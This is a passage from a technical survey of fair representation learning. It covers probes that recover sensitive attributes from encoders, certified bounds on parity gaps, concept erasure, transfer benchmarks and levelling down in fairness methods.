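3. Score the probes on the remaining representations.

The usual score is the AUC, the chance that the probe ranks a random member of one group above a random member of the other. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect prediction gives 1. Accuracy is harder to interpret when the groups differ in size. On the Adult census data, a probe that labels everyone male is 67% accurate, but its AUC is 0.5.

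Small test sets make it harder to tell whether a probe's AUC differs from 0.5. With 500 test people from each group, the AUC of a probe with no predictive power has a standard deviation of about 0.018, so chance could easily produce a score of 0.52 but is unlikely to produce 0.56.

An AUC also sets a minimum for the damage a vendor could do. Suppose no cut-off on the probe's score produces a demographic parity gap above d. The AUC can then be at most 1 − (1 − d)²/2. Turned around, this means that

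largest gap ≥ 1 − √(2(1 − AUC))

With a probe that has an AUC of 0.6, the vendor can therefore choose a cut-off that produces a gap of at least 10.6 percentage points. But a probe with an AUC of 0.5 does not set an upper limit on the gap, because a different probe might do better.

Linear probes are especially likely to miss recoverable information about the sensitive attribute. Suppose Z is a single normally distributed number with mean zero in both groups, and a standard deviation of 1 in group 0 and 2 in group 1. A linear probe can only rank people by the value of Z, so its AUC is 0.5. A probe that ranks people by their distance from zero has an AUC of 0.70. A vendor that refused everyone more than 1.36 from zero would refuse 17% of group 0 and 50% of group 1.

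### When the adversary fails and a probe succeeds

An adversarial encoder is trained against a classifier that tries to predict A, but that classifier's failure is weak evidence that A can't be recovered, as Elazar and Goldberg (2018) showed in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*. They trained encoders on tweets to predict either whether a tweet's deleted emojis were positive or negative, or whether the tweet mentioned another user. An adversary behind a gradient reversal layer tried to predict the writer's race, gender or age. The race labels came from a model that used location and wording, so they largely reflect dialect. Every group and label was equally common, so chance accuracy was 50%.

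The adversary's accuracy fell to about 50% and stayed there. After 50 passes through the data, the adversary for race on the sentiment task was right 49.0% of the time. Elazar and Goldberg then froze the encoder and trained a new network with the same architecture on the same tweets. It was right 56.0% of the time. The other encoders leaked too:

| Encoder's task | Attribute | Probe accuracy, no adversary | Probe accuracy, with adversary |
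|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | Race | 64.5% | 56.0% |
| Mention | Race | 71.5% | 63.1% |
| Mention | Gender | 60.1% | 58.5% |
| Mention | Age | 59.4% | 57.3% |

Measured from the 50% baseline, adversarial training removed 59% of the leak in the first row but only 16% of the gender leak.

A probe with the same architecture as the adversary can recover the sensitive attribute where the adversary failed, because the encoder no longer changes while the probe trains. In the minimal model of adversarial training described earlier, the adversary's score passes through zero whenever its weight w does, even though the group difference c is largest at that point. A probe trains against a fixed c, so its w has time to converge to the right value.

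On 166,000 tweets that the encoder was not trained on, the accuracy of recovering race on the sentiment task was even higher, at 59.7%. The encoder hid race best in its training tweets, so testing on those tweets understates how well race can be recovered.

Elazar and Goldberg also tried strengthening the adversary by giving it up to 8,000 hidden units, increasing its weight, or using several adversaries at once. These changes helped somewhat, but none removed all the demographic information. With weights above 5, the encoder could no longer learn its main task.

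In one of Elazar and Goldberg's experiments with unbalanced data, men wrote 80% of the positive tweets and women wrote 80% of the negative ones. A probe could then predict gender just by detecting sentiment, which any useful encoder for this task must preserve. Elazar and Goldberg therefore trained and tested their probes on balanced data. An owner who wants class-conditional invariance should also probe within each label separately, because differences in opposite directions can cancel when the labels are mixed.

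### Probing eight encoders on six datasets

Cerrato and colleagues ran a much larger test, on eight encoders and six datasets: Adult, COMPAS, a bank's marketing records, German credit records, and American census data from Alaska and from Hawaii. They chose those two states because linear models predicted race there much worse than more flexible models did, which suggested that race would be hard to remove.

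For each encoder and dataset, the researchers made 15 random splits into training and test data. On each split they tried 100 settings with three-fold cross-validation, then retrained the best one at 11 fairness weights from 0 to 1. This took about 225,000 model fits and produced 7,920 representations. They then tried to recover the sensitive attribute from each representation using AutoML, software that searches over types of model and their settings. This took another 110,000 fits, about 14 per representation.

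| Encoder | How it removes A | Output | Could probes recover A? |
|---|---|---|---|
| BinaryMI | Penalty on mutual information | Random bits | Near chance at strong settings |
| DetBinaryMI | Penalty on mutual information | Quantized values, no randomness | Near chance at strong settings |
| Variational fair autoencoder | MMD penalty | Random draws | Near chance at strong settings |
| ICVAE | Penalty on mutual information | Random draws | Near chance at strong settings |
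| DebiasClassifier | Gradient reversal | Continuous, deterministic | Well above chance at many or all settings |
| Deep Domain Confusion | MMD penalty | Continuous, deterministic | Well above chance at many or all settings |
| NVP | Moves A into one coordinate and sets it to zero | Continuous, deterministic | Well above chance at many or all settings |
| Zemel and colleagues' prototypes | Matches groups' average probabilities | Continuous, deterministic | Well above chance at many or all settings |

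The last row concerns the implementation that Cerrato and colleagues tested, which always returned the same continuous values for the same person. The original method can also be read as assigning each person to a prototype at random.

The eight encoders' own predictions were much more alike, with similar trade-offs between accuracy and demographic parity on most datasets. On COMPAS, the gradient-reversal encoder did best, but ethnicity could still be recovered from its representation. Cerrato and colleagues point out that when A and Y are correlated, a weak classifier tends to be fair simply because it predicts Y poorly.

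Cerrato and colleagues chose each encoder's settings for accuracy, with the fairness weight at zero. Adversarial training is sensitive to its settings, so the gradient-reversal encoder might have leaked less if they had tuned it to hide A. They also trained the probes on representations of the encoder's own training records. Elazar and Goldberg found A better hidden in such records, so this choice could make the leaks look smaller.

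### What a one-to-one network must keep

Cerrato and colleagues explain the difference between the two kinds of encoder with a theorem. If every layer of a deterministic network is one-to-one, two different inputs never receive the same representation. Z then determines X, so

I(Z; A) = I(X; A)

and the network has removed no information about A, however it was trained. They apply this to every network whose activation function is one-to-one, such as tanh or the sigmoid, "even if m < d", meaning even when a layer has fewer outputs than inputs.

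That last step is wrong in general. Suppose a person has two features, x₁ = A + u and x₂ = A + v, where u and v are independent standard normal numbers and A is 0 or 1. With equally large groups, the sum of the features predicts the group correctly 76% of the time. Now take a layer with one output:

z = tanh(x₁ − x₂) = tanh(u − v)

No probe can recover the group from z, because the group has cancelled out. Although tanh is one-to-one, subtraction can map different inputs, such as (3, 1) and (2, 0), to the same value, 2. A layer is one-to-one only if its weights also map all possible records to different values. For features that vary freely in d dimensions, this requires at least d outputs.

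The theorem is more likely to hold for records made of categories and whole numbers. If x₁ and x₂ are whole numbers, x₁ + √2·x₂ determines both, and almost any other weights would also work. But the information may then be in distant decimal places, where a probe trained on a sample can't use it. Cerrato and colleagues accept that probes can become less accurate even when the mutual information is constant. They add that computers round numbers. In 32-bit arithmetic, a sigmoid returns exactly 1 for every input above about 17, so everyone whose input is above that gets the same value.

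Their experiments also suggest that coarse or noisy output matters more for limiting leakage than whether the encoder is one-to-one. The theorem doesn't cover a gradient-reversal encoder with the ReLU activation, because ReLU turns every negative number into zero, but that encoder leaked as well. DetBinaryMI has no randomness, yet it leaked little at strong settings.

Adding noise to the codes makes the sensitive attribute harder to recover. If everyone in group 0 has the code 0 and everyone in group 1 has the code 0.01, a probe can separate the groups perfectly. Random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 lowers the best AUC to 0.53. The protection depends on releasing only one draw per person, because a vendor with 100 draws for each person could average them and raise the AUC to 0.76.

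### Probes on newer adversarial encoders

Adversarial training still gives mixed results in 2026. Kenfack and colleagues probed FairTFM, their gradient-reversal model for tabular data, on an Alabama income-prediction task. The AUC for predicting the sensitive attribute, averaged over sex, race and age, was 0.783 from the raw data, 0.746 from a model with the same backbone but no adversary, and 0.542 from FairTFM at its strongest setting.

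The paper calls its probes linear but names XGBoost, an ensemble of decision trees that can find nonlinear patterns. If it did use XGBoost, the low score is stronger evidence than the same score from a linear probe. The score is an average, though, and may still combine uneven results, since two attributes at 0.50 and a third at 0.626 would produce the same figure. The strongest setting also lost the most accuracy. At a milder setting, the AUC for predicting income was 0.805, close to the comparison model's 0.823.

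Paul, Ferrari and colleagues (2026) had less success in *Age Predictors Through the Lens of Generalization, Bias Mitigation, and Interpretability*. They trained a network to predict the age of mice from gene activity, while an adversary tried to predict each animal's sex, the tissue, the sequencing platform and the study the sample came from. To keep the adversary strong, they updated it five times in every training step. A logistic regression trained afterwards still recovered considerable information about these attributes. For comparison, they trained the same regression on shuffled labels to measure chance performance on that dataset.

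Raising the adversary's weight usually lowered the probe's score, though not steadily. A linear probe could recover the remaining information, so it should have been easy to find. Paul and colleagues give two possible reasons it remained: the adversary had limited capacity, and the attributes were correlated with age, which makes it hard to hide one without losing the other.

### A certificate from known densities

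Probes can find a leak but can't rule one out. Some encoders therefore come with a certificate, an upper limit on the parity gap of every classifier that anyone could train on Z. The quantity to limit is

largest gap = ½ Σ over z of |P(z | A = 0) − P(z | A = 1)|

or the matching integral if Z is continuous. This is the total variation distance between the groups' representations. A vendor reaches it by approving exactly those values of Z that are more common in one group. An ordinary neural network offers no way to calculate these probabilities, so each certified encoder needs some way around the problem.

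Fair normalizing flows, a method that Balunović, Ruoss and Vechev introduced in 2021, make the probabilities computable. A normalizing flow is an invertible network with a formula for how much it stretches or squeezes space at each point. The owner estimates the density p_a of each group's inputs and trains a separate flow f_a for each group. The density of the group's codes is then

q_a(z) = p_a(f_a⁻¹(z)) × |det J_a(z)|

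where J_a contains the derivatives of the inverse flow. Training pulls q₀ and q₁ together. Since the owner can compute both, the best adversary needs no training. The owner estimates that adversary's score from a sample of codes and adds a margin for sampling error.

With a single feature, a flow can be as simple as rescaling. Suppose incomes are normally distributed, with an average of $40,000 and a standard deviation of $10,000 in group 0, and $30,000 and $5,000 in group 1. Measured in thousands of dollars, the flows

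f₀(x) = (x − 40)/10 and f₁(x) = (x − 30)/5

give both groups standard normal codes, and the largest gap is zero. Each flow is one-to-one, but the pair is not, because $50,000 in group 0 and $35,000 in group 1 both become 1. The theorem on one-to-one networks therefore doesn't apply. The price, as Cerrato and colleagues note, is that the encoder needs to know each person's group when it is in use.

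The certificate depends on accurate density estimates, which are hard to obtain when records have many columns. If the estimate for group a is wrong by a total variation distance of ε_a, the true largest gap can exceed the calculated one by up to ε₀ + ε₁. A change in the population has the same effect as a bad estimate. For example, if the average income in group 1 rises to $35,000, that group's codes average 1 instead of 0. A probe can then reach an AUC of 0.76, and a vendor can create a gap of 38 percentage points.

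### A certificate from a short list of codes

FARE (Jovanović et al., 2023) avoids density estimation by using a decision tree as the encoder. The tree sorts people into a limited number of leaves, and everyone in a leaf receives the same code. The owner chooses the splits so that the leaves help predict the label but contain similar shares of each group.

The largest gap then depends on a few proportions that the owner can count. Suppose four leaves hold 40%, 30%, 20% and 10% of group 0, and 35%, 30%, 20% and 15% of group 1. The groups differ by 5, 0, 0 and 5 percentage points, and the largest gap is half the sum of these differences, or 5 percentage points.

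Those counts come from a sample, so the certificate needs a margin for error. A simple way to calculate one is to cover every decision a vendor could make. A vendor can approve or refuse each of the eight leaves, which gives 2⁸ = 256 possible decisions. Hoeffding's inequality limits how far a sample proportion is likely to be from the true one. If the owner holds back 5,000 people from each group and applies the inequality to all 256 decisions in both groups, every approval rate is within 3.2 percentage points of its measured value with 95% confidence. No vendor's gap can then exceed the measured maximum by more than 6.3 points.

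This calculation doesn't use an adversary, so a stronger adversary can't invalidate it. The argument fails for a continuous representation, which allows infinitely many different decisions. It also assumes that the 5,000 people and the people who come later are drawn at random from the same population.

### A certificate from a trained adversary

In *Fair Representation Learning with Controllable High Confidence Guarantees via Adversarial Inference*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2025) let the owner choose in advance the largest acceptable gap ε and the acceptable probability δ of releasing an encoder that exceeds it. FARE also gives a limit that holds with high probability, but Luo and colleagues say its users can't set ε and δ together.

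The FRG method splits the data into two parts. It trains an encoder and then an adversary on the first part, and keeps the second part for a test. If the encoder fails the test, FRG returns "No Solution Found" instead of an encoder.

The adversary looks for the classifier with the largest parity gap. For yes-or-no predictions and two groups, Luo and colleagues prove that

gap = |Cov(Ŷ, A)| / Var(A)

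If group 1 makes up a share π of the population and the approval rates for groups 0 and 1 are p₀ and p₁, the covariance between group membership and approval is π(1 − π)(p₁ − p₀). The variance of group membership is π(1 − π), so dividing the covariance by the variance gives the difference in approval rates, p₁ − p₀. An adversary that maximises the covariance therefore also maximises this difference.

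To test the encoder, the owner pairs each held-out member of group 0 with one of group 1 and subtracts the adversary's prediction for the first from its prediction for the second. The average difference estimates the gap, and a standard t-test gives its confidence interval. Suppose there are 2,000 pairs, and the adversary predicts "group 1" for 54% of group 1 and 50% of group 0. The estimated gap is 4 points, and with δ = 0.05 the upper limit is 7.1 points. The encoder passes if the owner set ε at 0.08 but fails at 0.05.

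On three real datasets, each of six other methods either exceeded the chosen limit with a probability of at least 0.1 or predicted less accurately than FRG. FRG's guarantee, like LAFTR's bound, assumes the best possible adversary, but the experiments use one trained in the ordinary way. Luo and colleagues considered theoretical bounds that need no trained adversary, but found them too loose to be practical.

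FRG, like FARE, assumes that future records come from the same distribution as the test data. If the inputs of group a shift by a total variation distance d_a, the approval rate of any classifier that uses a fixed encoder can change by at most d_a in that group. The gap between the two groups' approval rates can therefore grow by up to d₀ + d₁, so a certified limit of 5 points must rise to 15 if each group has shifted by 0.05. The owner has to estimate d₀ and d₁ from the new population, because the certificate contains no information about them.

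### Erasing group averages in a kernel space

Another family of methods, called concept erasure, edits the representation directly. Many of these methods find the directions in Z that let a linear classifier predict A, and remove them. They would leave the earlier example untouched, where the groups have the same average but different spreads. Mogharabin, Kaplan and colleagues (2026), in *KINDER*, extend the idea to nonlinear differences in three steps:

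1. Replace Z with M new features of the form √(2/M)·cos(ω·Z + b), where ω and b are random. The new vector, X̃, approximates a Gaussian kernel, a measure of similarity that can capture nonlinear patterns.
2. Keep a running average of X̃ for each group. Mogharabin and colleagues call these averages prototypes.
3. Find the directions in which the prototypes differ, and remove them from X̃. With two groups there is one direction u, and the cleaned representation is R = X̃ − (X̃·u)u.

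In the earlier example, the average of cos(z) is 0.61 in the group where z has a standard deviation of 1 and 0.14 in the group where it is 2. The cosine turns a difference in spread into a difference in averages, which the projection can remove.

The basic version of KINDER guarantees that R has the same average in every group. Higher-order versions also match the groups' covariances and some further statistics. Mogharabin and colleagues prove that R is fully independent of A only under stronger assumptions, for instance that the chosen statistics determine the whole distribution. Without such an assumption, R can still carry much information about A. If M is 512 and there are two groups, the basic version removes one direction and keeps 511. When Z has far fewer than 511 coordinates, the remaining features will usually still determine Z, and a nonlinear probe may recover A from them.

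Small groups weaken the guarantee further because the prototypes are estimates. For the basic version with two groups, ignoring the error from running averages, the paper's 95% limit on the error in a prototype is about 0.12 if the smaller group has 10,000 members and about 1.2 if it has 100. A limit of 1.2 is nearly useless for vectors whose length can't exceed 1.41.

In their main comparisons, Mogharabin and colleagues measured the fairness of predictions. On tweets labelled by dialect, KINDER narrowed the largest gap in true positive rates for any class from 25.6 to 16.7 points, while accuracy fell from 80.1% to 79.2%. The best of five other erasure methods narrowed the gap to 23.6 points. But when they used one type of network to predict the length of intensive-care stays, the average error for the worst-off combination of race, sex and age rose from 5.55 to 7.01. A representation can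 also produce fairer predictions and still leak the sensitive attribute, as the COMPAS result showed.

KINDER computes u from the group averages in its training data. If the groups differ along another direction in a new population, the projection removes the wrong direction.

### Why a new population needs a new probe

A probe's score reflects the joint distribution of Z and A, which depends on the population as well as the encoder. In the earlier hospital example, a rise in prevalence alone made the marginal encoder's output reveal patients' groups, so an AUC of 0.5 on the old population would not have ruled out a leak in the new one.

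A probe can also rely on correlations specific to its data. Barrett, Kementchedjhieva and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes Revisited*, retested the probe that had recovered protected attributes from Elazar and Goldberg's encoder for predicting mentions. It did poorly on new samples, both from the same domain and from other domains, and they concluded that it had relied on such correlations. The probe's original scores may therefore overstate what a vendor could learn about new people.

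However, the sensitive attribute may still be recoverable in the new population even when an old probe fails to recover it. In the income example, both groups' codes have the same distribution at first, so a probe trained on them can't distinguish the groups. After incomes in group 1 rise, that probe would still do no better than chance, while a new one could reach an AUC of 0.76. The owner therefore has to train new probes on the representations of people from the new population whose sensitive attribute is known.

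## Benchmark results on the training population and on new prediction tasks

A data owner needs to know how accurate and fair models built on Z will be, and how much information about A remains in Z. In most benchmarks, researchers shuffle a dataset, train on one part and test on the rest, so the two parts differ only by chance. Some also test Z on new prediction tasks, called transfer tasks.

### LAFTR's original experiments

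The claim that fair representations carry over to new tasks rests largely on experiments by Madras and colleagues. They first tested LAFTR on a task it was trained for, predicting income in the Adult census data with sex as the sensitive attribute. They froze the encoder and trained a classifier with no fairness term on its output, using data from people the encoder had not seen. This classifier represented a vendor interested only in accuracy. They ran the experiment seven times for each fairness weight γ and plotted the medians.

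The adversary designed for a given fairness criterion tended to give the best accuracy when the gap on that criterion was small. At larger gaps the results were uneven, which Madras and colleagues attribute to unstable training. Their curves show only the best trade-offs among the weights they tried, so a data owner who must choose one weight in advance may do somewhat worse.

For the transfer tasks, Madras and colleagues used Heritage Health, a set of insurance claims and physician records for over 60,000 patients. The sensitive attribute was whether a patient was over 70. The encoder learned to rebuild each patient's record. Only the adversary used the training label, the Charlson index, which estimates the risk of death from a patient's other illnesses. The researchers then divided the 20,000 test patients into new training, validation and test sets, and used these to train classifiers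 that predicted whether a patient had filed a claim for each of ten groups of medical conditions.

The equalized odds gap (the sum of the differences between groups in false positive and false negative rates) averaged 26.1 points across the ten tasks for classifiers trained on the raw data and 15.8 points for those using LAFTR. Three other transferred representations, two of them trained with some form of fairness constraint, averaged between 23 and 25 points. LAFTR had the smallest gap of the five on seven tasks and a smaller gap than the raw data on all ten, but it was slightly less accurate than the other models. The paper's text gives the average reduction as about 20%, but its task-by-task figures give about 41%.

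Some gaps remained large. On metabolic conditions, LAFTR lowered the gap only from 51.0 to 43.9 points. The improvement had no theoretical guarantee, because the adversary compared patients with the same Charlson label rather than the same label on the new task. LAFTR's results also vary between runs, and the task-by-task figures have no error bars to show by how much.

In *Learning Fair and Transferable Representations* (2020), Oneto, Donini and colleagues tested linear versions of LAFTR and of Edwards and Storkey's encoder. They trained each encoder on all tasks but one, froze it, and fitted a final layer for the remaining task. The table gives the demographic parity gap between men and women in percentage points, averaged over the possible predictions. The last column is for a shared representation trained without a fairness constraint.

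| Data | LAFTR, training tasks | LAFTR, new task | Edwards and Storkey, training tasks | Edwards and Storkey, new task | No constraint, new task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| School exams | 1.7 | 4.4 | 1.8 | 4.1 | 8.8 |
| University grades | 2.1 | 2.9 | 2.7 | 3.3 | 7.5 |
| Film ratings | 1.4 | 3.1 | 1.2 | 3.0 | 12.8 |

Both encoders lost some fairness on new tasks but remained much fairer than the unconstrained representation. They were also less accurate. On university grades, LAFTR's error score was 22.0, compared with 15.6 for the unconstrained representation. In the school data, each task is to predict exam scores at one school, so a new task means new pupils at another school. Part of the loss of fairness there may come from this change of population.

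### TransFair and the cost of training for one task

Pouget and colleagues object that most papers test an encoder only on the task used to train it. Such a test cannot distinguish a representation that keeps much of the information in the data from one that keeps almost none. Replacing Z with the yes-or-no output of a classifier trained on it would not change the accuracy and fairness scores, although that single bit would be useless for almost any other purpose.

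The TransFair benchmark adds four transfer tasks to each of two datasets. The first dataset covers 183,896 working Californians from the American Community Survey, with sex as the sensitive attribute and an income above $50,000 as the training label. The second is Heritage Health, with age, split at 60, as the sensitive attribute and the Charlson index as the training label. In the table, agreement is the share of people whose transfer label matches their training label, and the parity gap is for a classifier trained on the raw data.

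| Dataset | Transfer task | Agreement | Parity gap, raw data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Californian workers | Earnings | 86.3% | 6.6 points |
| Californian workers | Income above $30,000 | 81.0% | 5.5 points |
| Californian workers | Travel time to work | 59.3% | 6.6 points |
| Californian workers | Weeks worked | 54.5% | 5.4 points |
| Heritage Health | METAB3 (metabolic) | 70.3% | 39.4 points |
| Heritage Health | NEUMENT (neurological) | 63.3% | 24.2 points |
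| Heritage Health | ARTHSPIN (joints and spine) | 61.9% | 17.4 points |
| Heritage Health | MSC2a3 (miscellaneous) | 50.0% | 20.1 points |

Pouget and colleagues treat 50% agreement as a sign that two labels are unrelated. This is exact only if at least one of the labels applies to half the people. For example, two unrelated labels that each apply to 30% of people agree 58% of the time.

The benchmark covers five methods: FARE, fair normalizing flows, sIPM-LFR, CVIB and FCRL. All five did reasonably well on tasks closely related to the training label and worse on weakly related ones. On Heritage Health, some representations trained to be fair produced larger parity gaps on weakly related tasks than the raw data did. FARE achieved a reasonable trade-off between accuracy and fairness on every task when trained directly on that task's label, so the tasks were not too hard.

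A fair representation can give a larger parity gap than raw data because its invariance is only approximate. The raw data give a gap of 35.8 points on the Charlson index and 20.1 points on MSC2a3. An encoder that limits every classifier's gap to 30 points would improve on the raw data for the Charlson index but could still do worse on MSC2a3. If the encoder has also discarded the features that best predict the new label, a classifier may have to rely on the remaining information, including traces of age.

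Adding a reconstruction loss made FARE much better on weakly related tasks but worse on closely related ones. For sIPM-LFR and CVIB, Pouget and colleagues replaced the task loss with a reconstruction loss, which helped slightly on some tasks, such as weeks worked, but not on MSC2a3. Preserving more detail can also require FARE to use thousands of different codes, and its certificate generally can't be computed above about 200.

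TransFair is only indirect evidence about LAFTR or FFVAE, because none of the five methods it tests is a plain adversarial encoder or a disentangled one. The closest is sIPM-LFR, which builds on adversarial training but measures the distance between groups differently. TransFair's warning applies most clearly to an adversarial encoder trained with a task loss and no reconstruction, as LAFTR was on Adult, since no part of that encoder's loss encourages it to keep information the task doesn't need. FFVAE and the version of LAFTR used for transfer both include reconstruction. The benchmark also measures only demographic parity, so its results don't show how well the methods would satisfy equalized odds on the same tasks.

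### Comparing each group with ordinary training

The gap between groups can shrink because the worse-off group gained or because the better-off group lost. Results for each group show which happened, and several benchmarks report them. *An Empirical Characterization of Fair Machine Learning For Clinical Risk Prediction* (Pfohl, Foryciarz and Shah, 2020) used patient records. *Improving the Fairness of Chest X-ray Classifiers* (Zhang, Dullerud and colleagues, 2022) used X-rays from two American hospitals. *Leveling Down in Computer Vision* (Zietlow, Lohaus and colleagues, 2022) used photographs of celebrities, and *MEDFAIR* (Zong, Yang and Hospedales, 2022) compared methods on ten sets of medical images.

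| Benchmark | Adversarial or disentangled methods | Result for the worst-off group | Statistical comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pfohl and colleagues | None; six penalties on predictions | Usually worse, with exceptions | Mean and spread over ten models |
| Zhang and colleagues | One adversary, which sees only the predicted score | No method beat balanced training | 95% bootstrap intervals |
| Zietlow and colleagues | One adversarial method | Worse under every existing method | Mean over 13 labels |
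| Zong and colleagues | LAFTR, CFAIR and LNL (adversarial); EnD and ODR (disentangled) | No method significantly beat ordinary training | Friedman and Nemenyi tests |

MEDFAIR, a benchmark by Zong and colleagues, provides the most direct evidence on encoders. They trained over 7,000 models on data that included X-rays, brain scans and photographs of skin, with age, sex, race or skin type as the sensitive attribute. For each combination of dataset and attribute, they ranked 11 methods, including ordinary training and ODR, the method of Sarhan and colleagues with perpendicular means. They used the Friedman test to check whether the average ranks differed by more than chance, and the Nemenyi test to identify which pairs differed. On test images from the training population, no method was significantly better than ordinary training on the worst group's AUC, the gap in AUC between groups or the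 overall AUC.

Some methods may be better than others despite that result. With 11 methods and 20 combinations of dataset and attribute, the Nemenyi test detects a difference between two methods only if their average ranks are at least about 3.4 places apart. It could therefore miss a modest benefit, or one limited to one kind of dataset.

Zong and colleagues compared two rules for selecting among ordinary models. The first picked the model with the best overall validation performance. The second considered only models where no group could gain without another losing, and picked the one with the best worst-group AUC. The second rule gave significantly better worst-group results on test data, with no significant loss in overall AUC. A model owner can therefore help the worst-off group without a fair encoder. If a benchmark applies different selection rules to different methods, a gain that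 appears to come from an encoder may instead come from the rule.

Zhang and colleagues compared nine methods on more than half a million X-ray images, with race, sex and age as the sensitive attributes. Their main baseline was ordinary training on data resampled so that the groups were equally large. No method beat it on any measure. Methods that aimed at equalized odds could close the gap between groups if the fairness weight was high enough, but the AUC fell and the predicted probabilities became less reliable. At every weight, whenever a group's true positive rate rose, its false positive rate rose too.

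Part of the measured gap may come from errors in the X-ray labels, which software assigned by reading radiologists' reports. A radiologist checked 1,200 reports that the software had marked as showing no disease and found that only 64.1% reported none. The labels were least accurate for patients over 80, the group for which the models also appeared to perform worst.

Pfohl and colleagues found a few exceptions to the general loss in performance. They tested 25 combinations of database, outcome and sensitive attribute, using records from Stanford, a Boston intensive care unit and an insurance database of over 8 million patients. Penalties for equalized odds or equal opportunity almost always lowered performance in every group, more so as the weight on the penalty increased. Penalties for demographic parity had more varied effects. In the Stanford data, one such penalty raised the AUC for predicting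 readmission among Black patients from 0.66 to 0.69. But the test set contained only about 780 Black patients, roughly 45 of whom were readmitted, so the rise could be due to chance.

In *Rethinking Fair Representation Learning for Performance-Sensitive Tasks*, Jones, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues (2024) cite all four benchmarks as evidence that fair representation learning gives no consistent improvement over ordinary training, and prove that it cannot improve predictions on an unchanged population. The benchmark results are consistent with the proof, but not all of them are evidence about adversarial or disentangled encoders. Pfohl and colleagues tested neither kind, and the adversary in the X-ray study did not receive the representation as input. Kenfack and colleagues' 2026 gradient-reversal model also became fairer but lost some accuracy.

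### How a gap can narrow without helping anyone

Levelling down means narrowing a gap by making results worse for at least one group and better for none. Equalized odds permits it because a model that guesses at random satisfies the criterion. Suppose a model detects 95% of sick patients in group 0 and 85% in group 1. Replacing half of its answers with coin tosses lowers these rates to 72.5% and 67.5%. The gap halves, but the model misses more sick patients in both groups.

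Zietlow and colleagues tested existing fairness methods on CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs with labels such as "eyeglasses". The methods included oversampling, fairness penalties and an adversarial method that removes information from a network's internal features. All of them lowered accuracy for both men and women, and lowered it more for the group with better results.

Their explanation is that deep networks can fit training images almost perfectly, so both groups have almost no training error and a penalty on the difference between their errors has almost nothing to correct. The gap appears on new images because the network generalises less well for one group. This explanation applies to criteria that a perfect classifier satisfies, such as equalized odds, but not to demographic parity. It is also less complete for an adversary that takes Z as input, because Z may contain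 group information even when every training prediction is correct.

If poor generalisation causes the gap, more varied training data should help. Zietlow and colleagues used an image generator to blend photographs with the same label, and added more of the blended images for whichever group had the lowest accuracy. With four groups defined by sex and label, and 160,000 training images, accuracy in the worst group rose from 61.7% to 68.1%, although average accuracy fell from 87.4% to 85.8%. With two groups and 10,000 images, the worst group's accuracy rose from 85.7% to 85.9%, but the gap in true positive rates widened from 23.2 to 25.0 points, so this result would be a failure on a benchmark that measured only the gap.

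*The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* (2023) traces levelling down to the fairness criteria themselves, which require equal rates but do not specify how high the rates should be. For example, true positive rates of 60% in both groups satisfy equal opportunity just as rates of 90% do. Developers then choose the most accurate model that meets the criterion, and making the better-served group worse off is often the way to meet it with the least loss of accuracy. The article gives two broad cases in which levelling down need not occur: when model selection fails, and when a model is too simple to treat the groups differently.

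### When a narrower gap is worth a loss

The answer to this dispute depends on whether one group gains what the other loses. Zong and colleagues distinguish diagnosis from the allocation of scarce resources. Missing a tumour in one group does not help anyone in another, so for diagnosis they favour max-min fairness, which judges a model by its results for the worst-off group. When intensive care beds are scarce, however, a bed denied to one patient goes to another, and they consider equality between groups important. Even then, a model that ranks everyone's needs less accurately will give more beds to patients who need them less.

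Zhang and colleagues also favour judging models by the worst-off group. They point out that an owner can always equalise such a model later by worsening the other groups' results, but that improving a model that is equally poor for every group is much harder. They also think some gaps need no correction. For example, older patients often have several illnesses at once, which can make their X-rays harder to interpret however the model was trained. *What makes clinical machine learning fair?* similarly argues that any difference between groups deserves ethical scrutiny, even one that favours a disadvantaged group, but that not all differences carry equal weight.

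If the labels record biased past decisions, as in the earlier example of an employer's records, apparent levelling down may be a correction, which complicates the case against accepting a loss. This defence requires evidence about the labels, such as the radiologist's check of the X-ray reports.

Pfohl and colleagues argue that a fairness constraint should be judged by what happens to patients once doctors act on the model's predictions, rather than by error rates. Anderson, Shaikh and colleagues (2026), in *A Decision-Theoretic Perspective on Fairness in Clinical Predictive Models*, apply this idea to UTICalc, a calculator for urinary tract infections that its developers revised to treat racial groups more fairly. The revision brought the groups' true positive rates closer together, but Anderson and colleagues argue that this measure is not enough. They combine the predictions with the value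 of the outcomes that follow from testing and treatment, so that missed infections and unnecessary tests are weighted by the harm they do.

### What a random split cannot show

A random split gives the training and test sets the same distribution, apart from sampling error. In the earlier one-bit example, the marginal encoder would have a parity gap of zero on any sufficiently large random test set, but a gap of 9 points after the disease became more common in one group. A larger test set would make the estimate of zero more precise but would not reveal the later gap. Confidence intervals and significance tests would not reveal it either, because they estimate how much results would vary between samples from one population.

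A random split of one hospital's data does not reveal how large a classifier's parity gap would be at another hospital. The X-ray data that Zhang and colleagues used show how much the two gaps can differ. The labels record no disease in 44.3% of images of Black patients and 34.6% of images of white patients at the Boston hospital, compared with 11.7% and 9.4% at Stanford. Splitting the Boston data at random keeps the difference of nearly 10 points in both halves, while the difference at Stanford is just over 2 points. If a classifier satisfied equalized odds at both hospitals, with a true positive rate 60 points above its false positive rate, its parity gap would be 5.8 points in Boston and 1.4 at Stanford.

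Random splits also mix years. Pfohl and colleagues used Stanford records from 1990 to 2020 and chose test patients at random, so a model could learn from patients admitted after some of those it was tested on. A hospital, by contrast, always applies a model to patients admitted after those in its training data. A group missing from the records is missing from both the training and test sets, so the test gives no error rate for it.

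## Experiments on images whose underlying factors are known

Computer-generated images let researchers check exactly whether an encoder has separated the factors behind its data. Each image in the dSprites dataset shows a white shape on a black background and is defined by five factors: shape, size, orientation, horizontal position and vertical position. The dataset contains all 737,280 combinations. A researcher can treat shape as the sensitive attribute and position as the label, choose how strongly they are correlated in training, and then change only that correlation in the test set. A given combination of factors always looks the same, so any loss of accuracy or fairness comes from correlation shift alone. Researchers can also introduce a correlation by altering real images, for example by colouring handwritten digits.

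### Unfairness without any correlation

In the easiest case, the label and the sensitive attribute are independent. Predictions can still favour one group if the image mixes the two factors. Suppose the label Y and the sensitive attribute A are separate fair coin tosses, and the image shows only whether at least one coin came up heads. The most accurate rule predicts Y = heads whenever the image shows that at least one did. It is right 75% of the time, but it predicts heads for everyone with A = heads and for only half of the others, so the demographic parity gap is 50 points.

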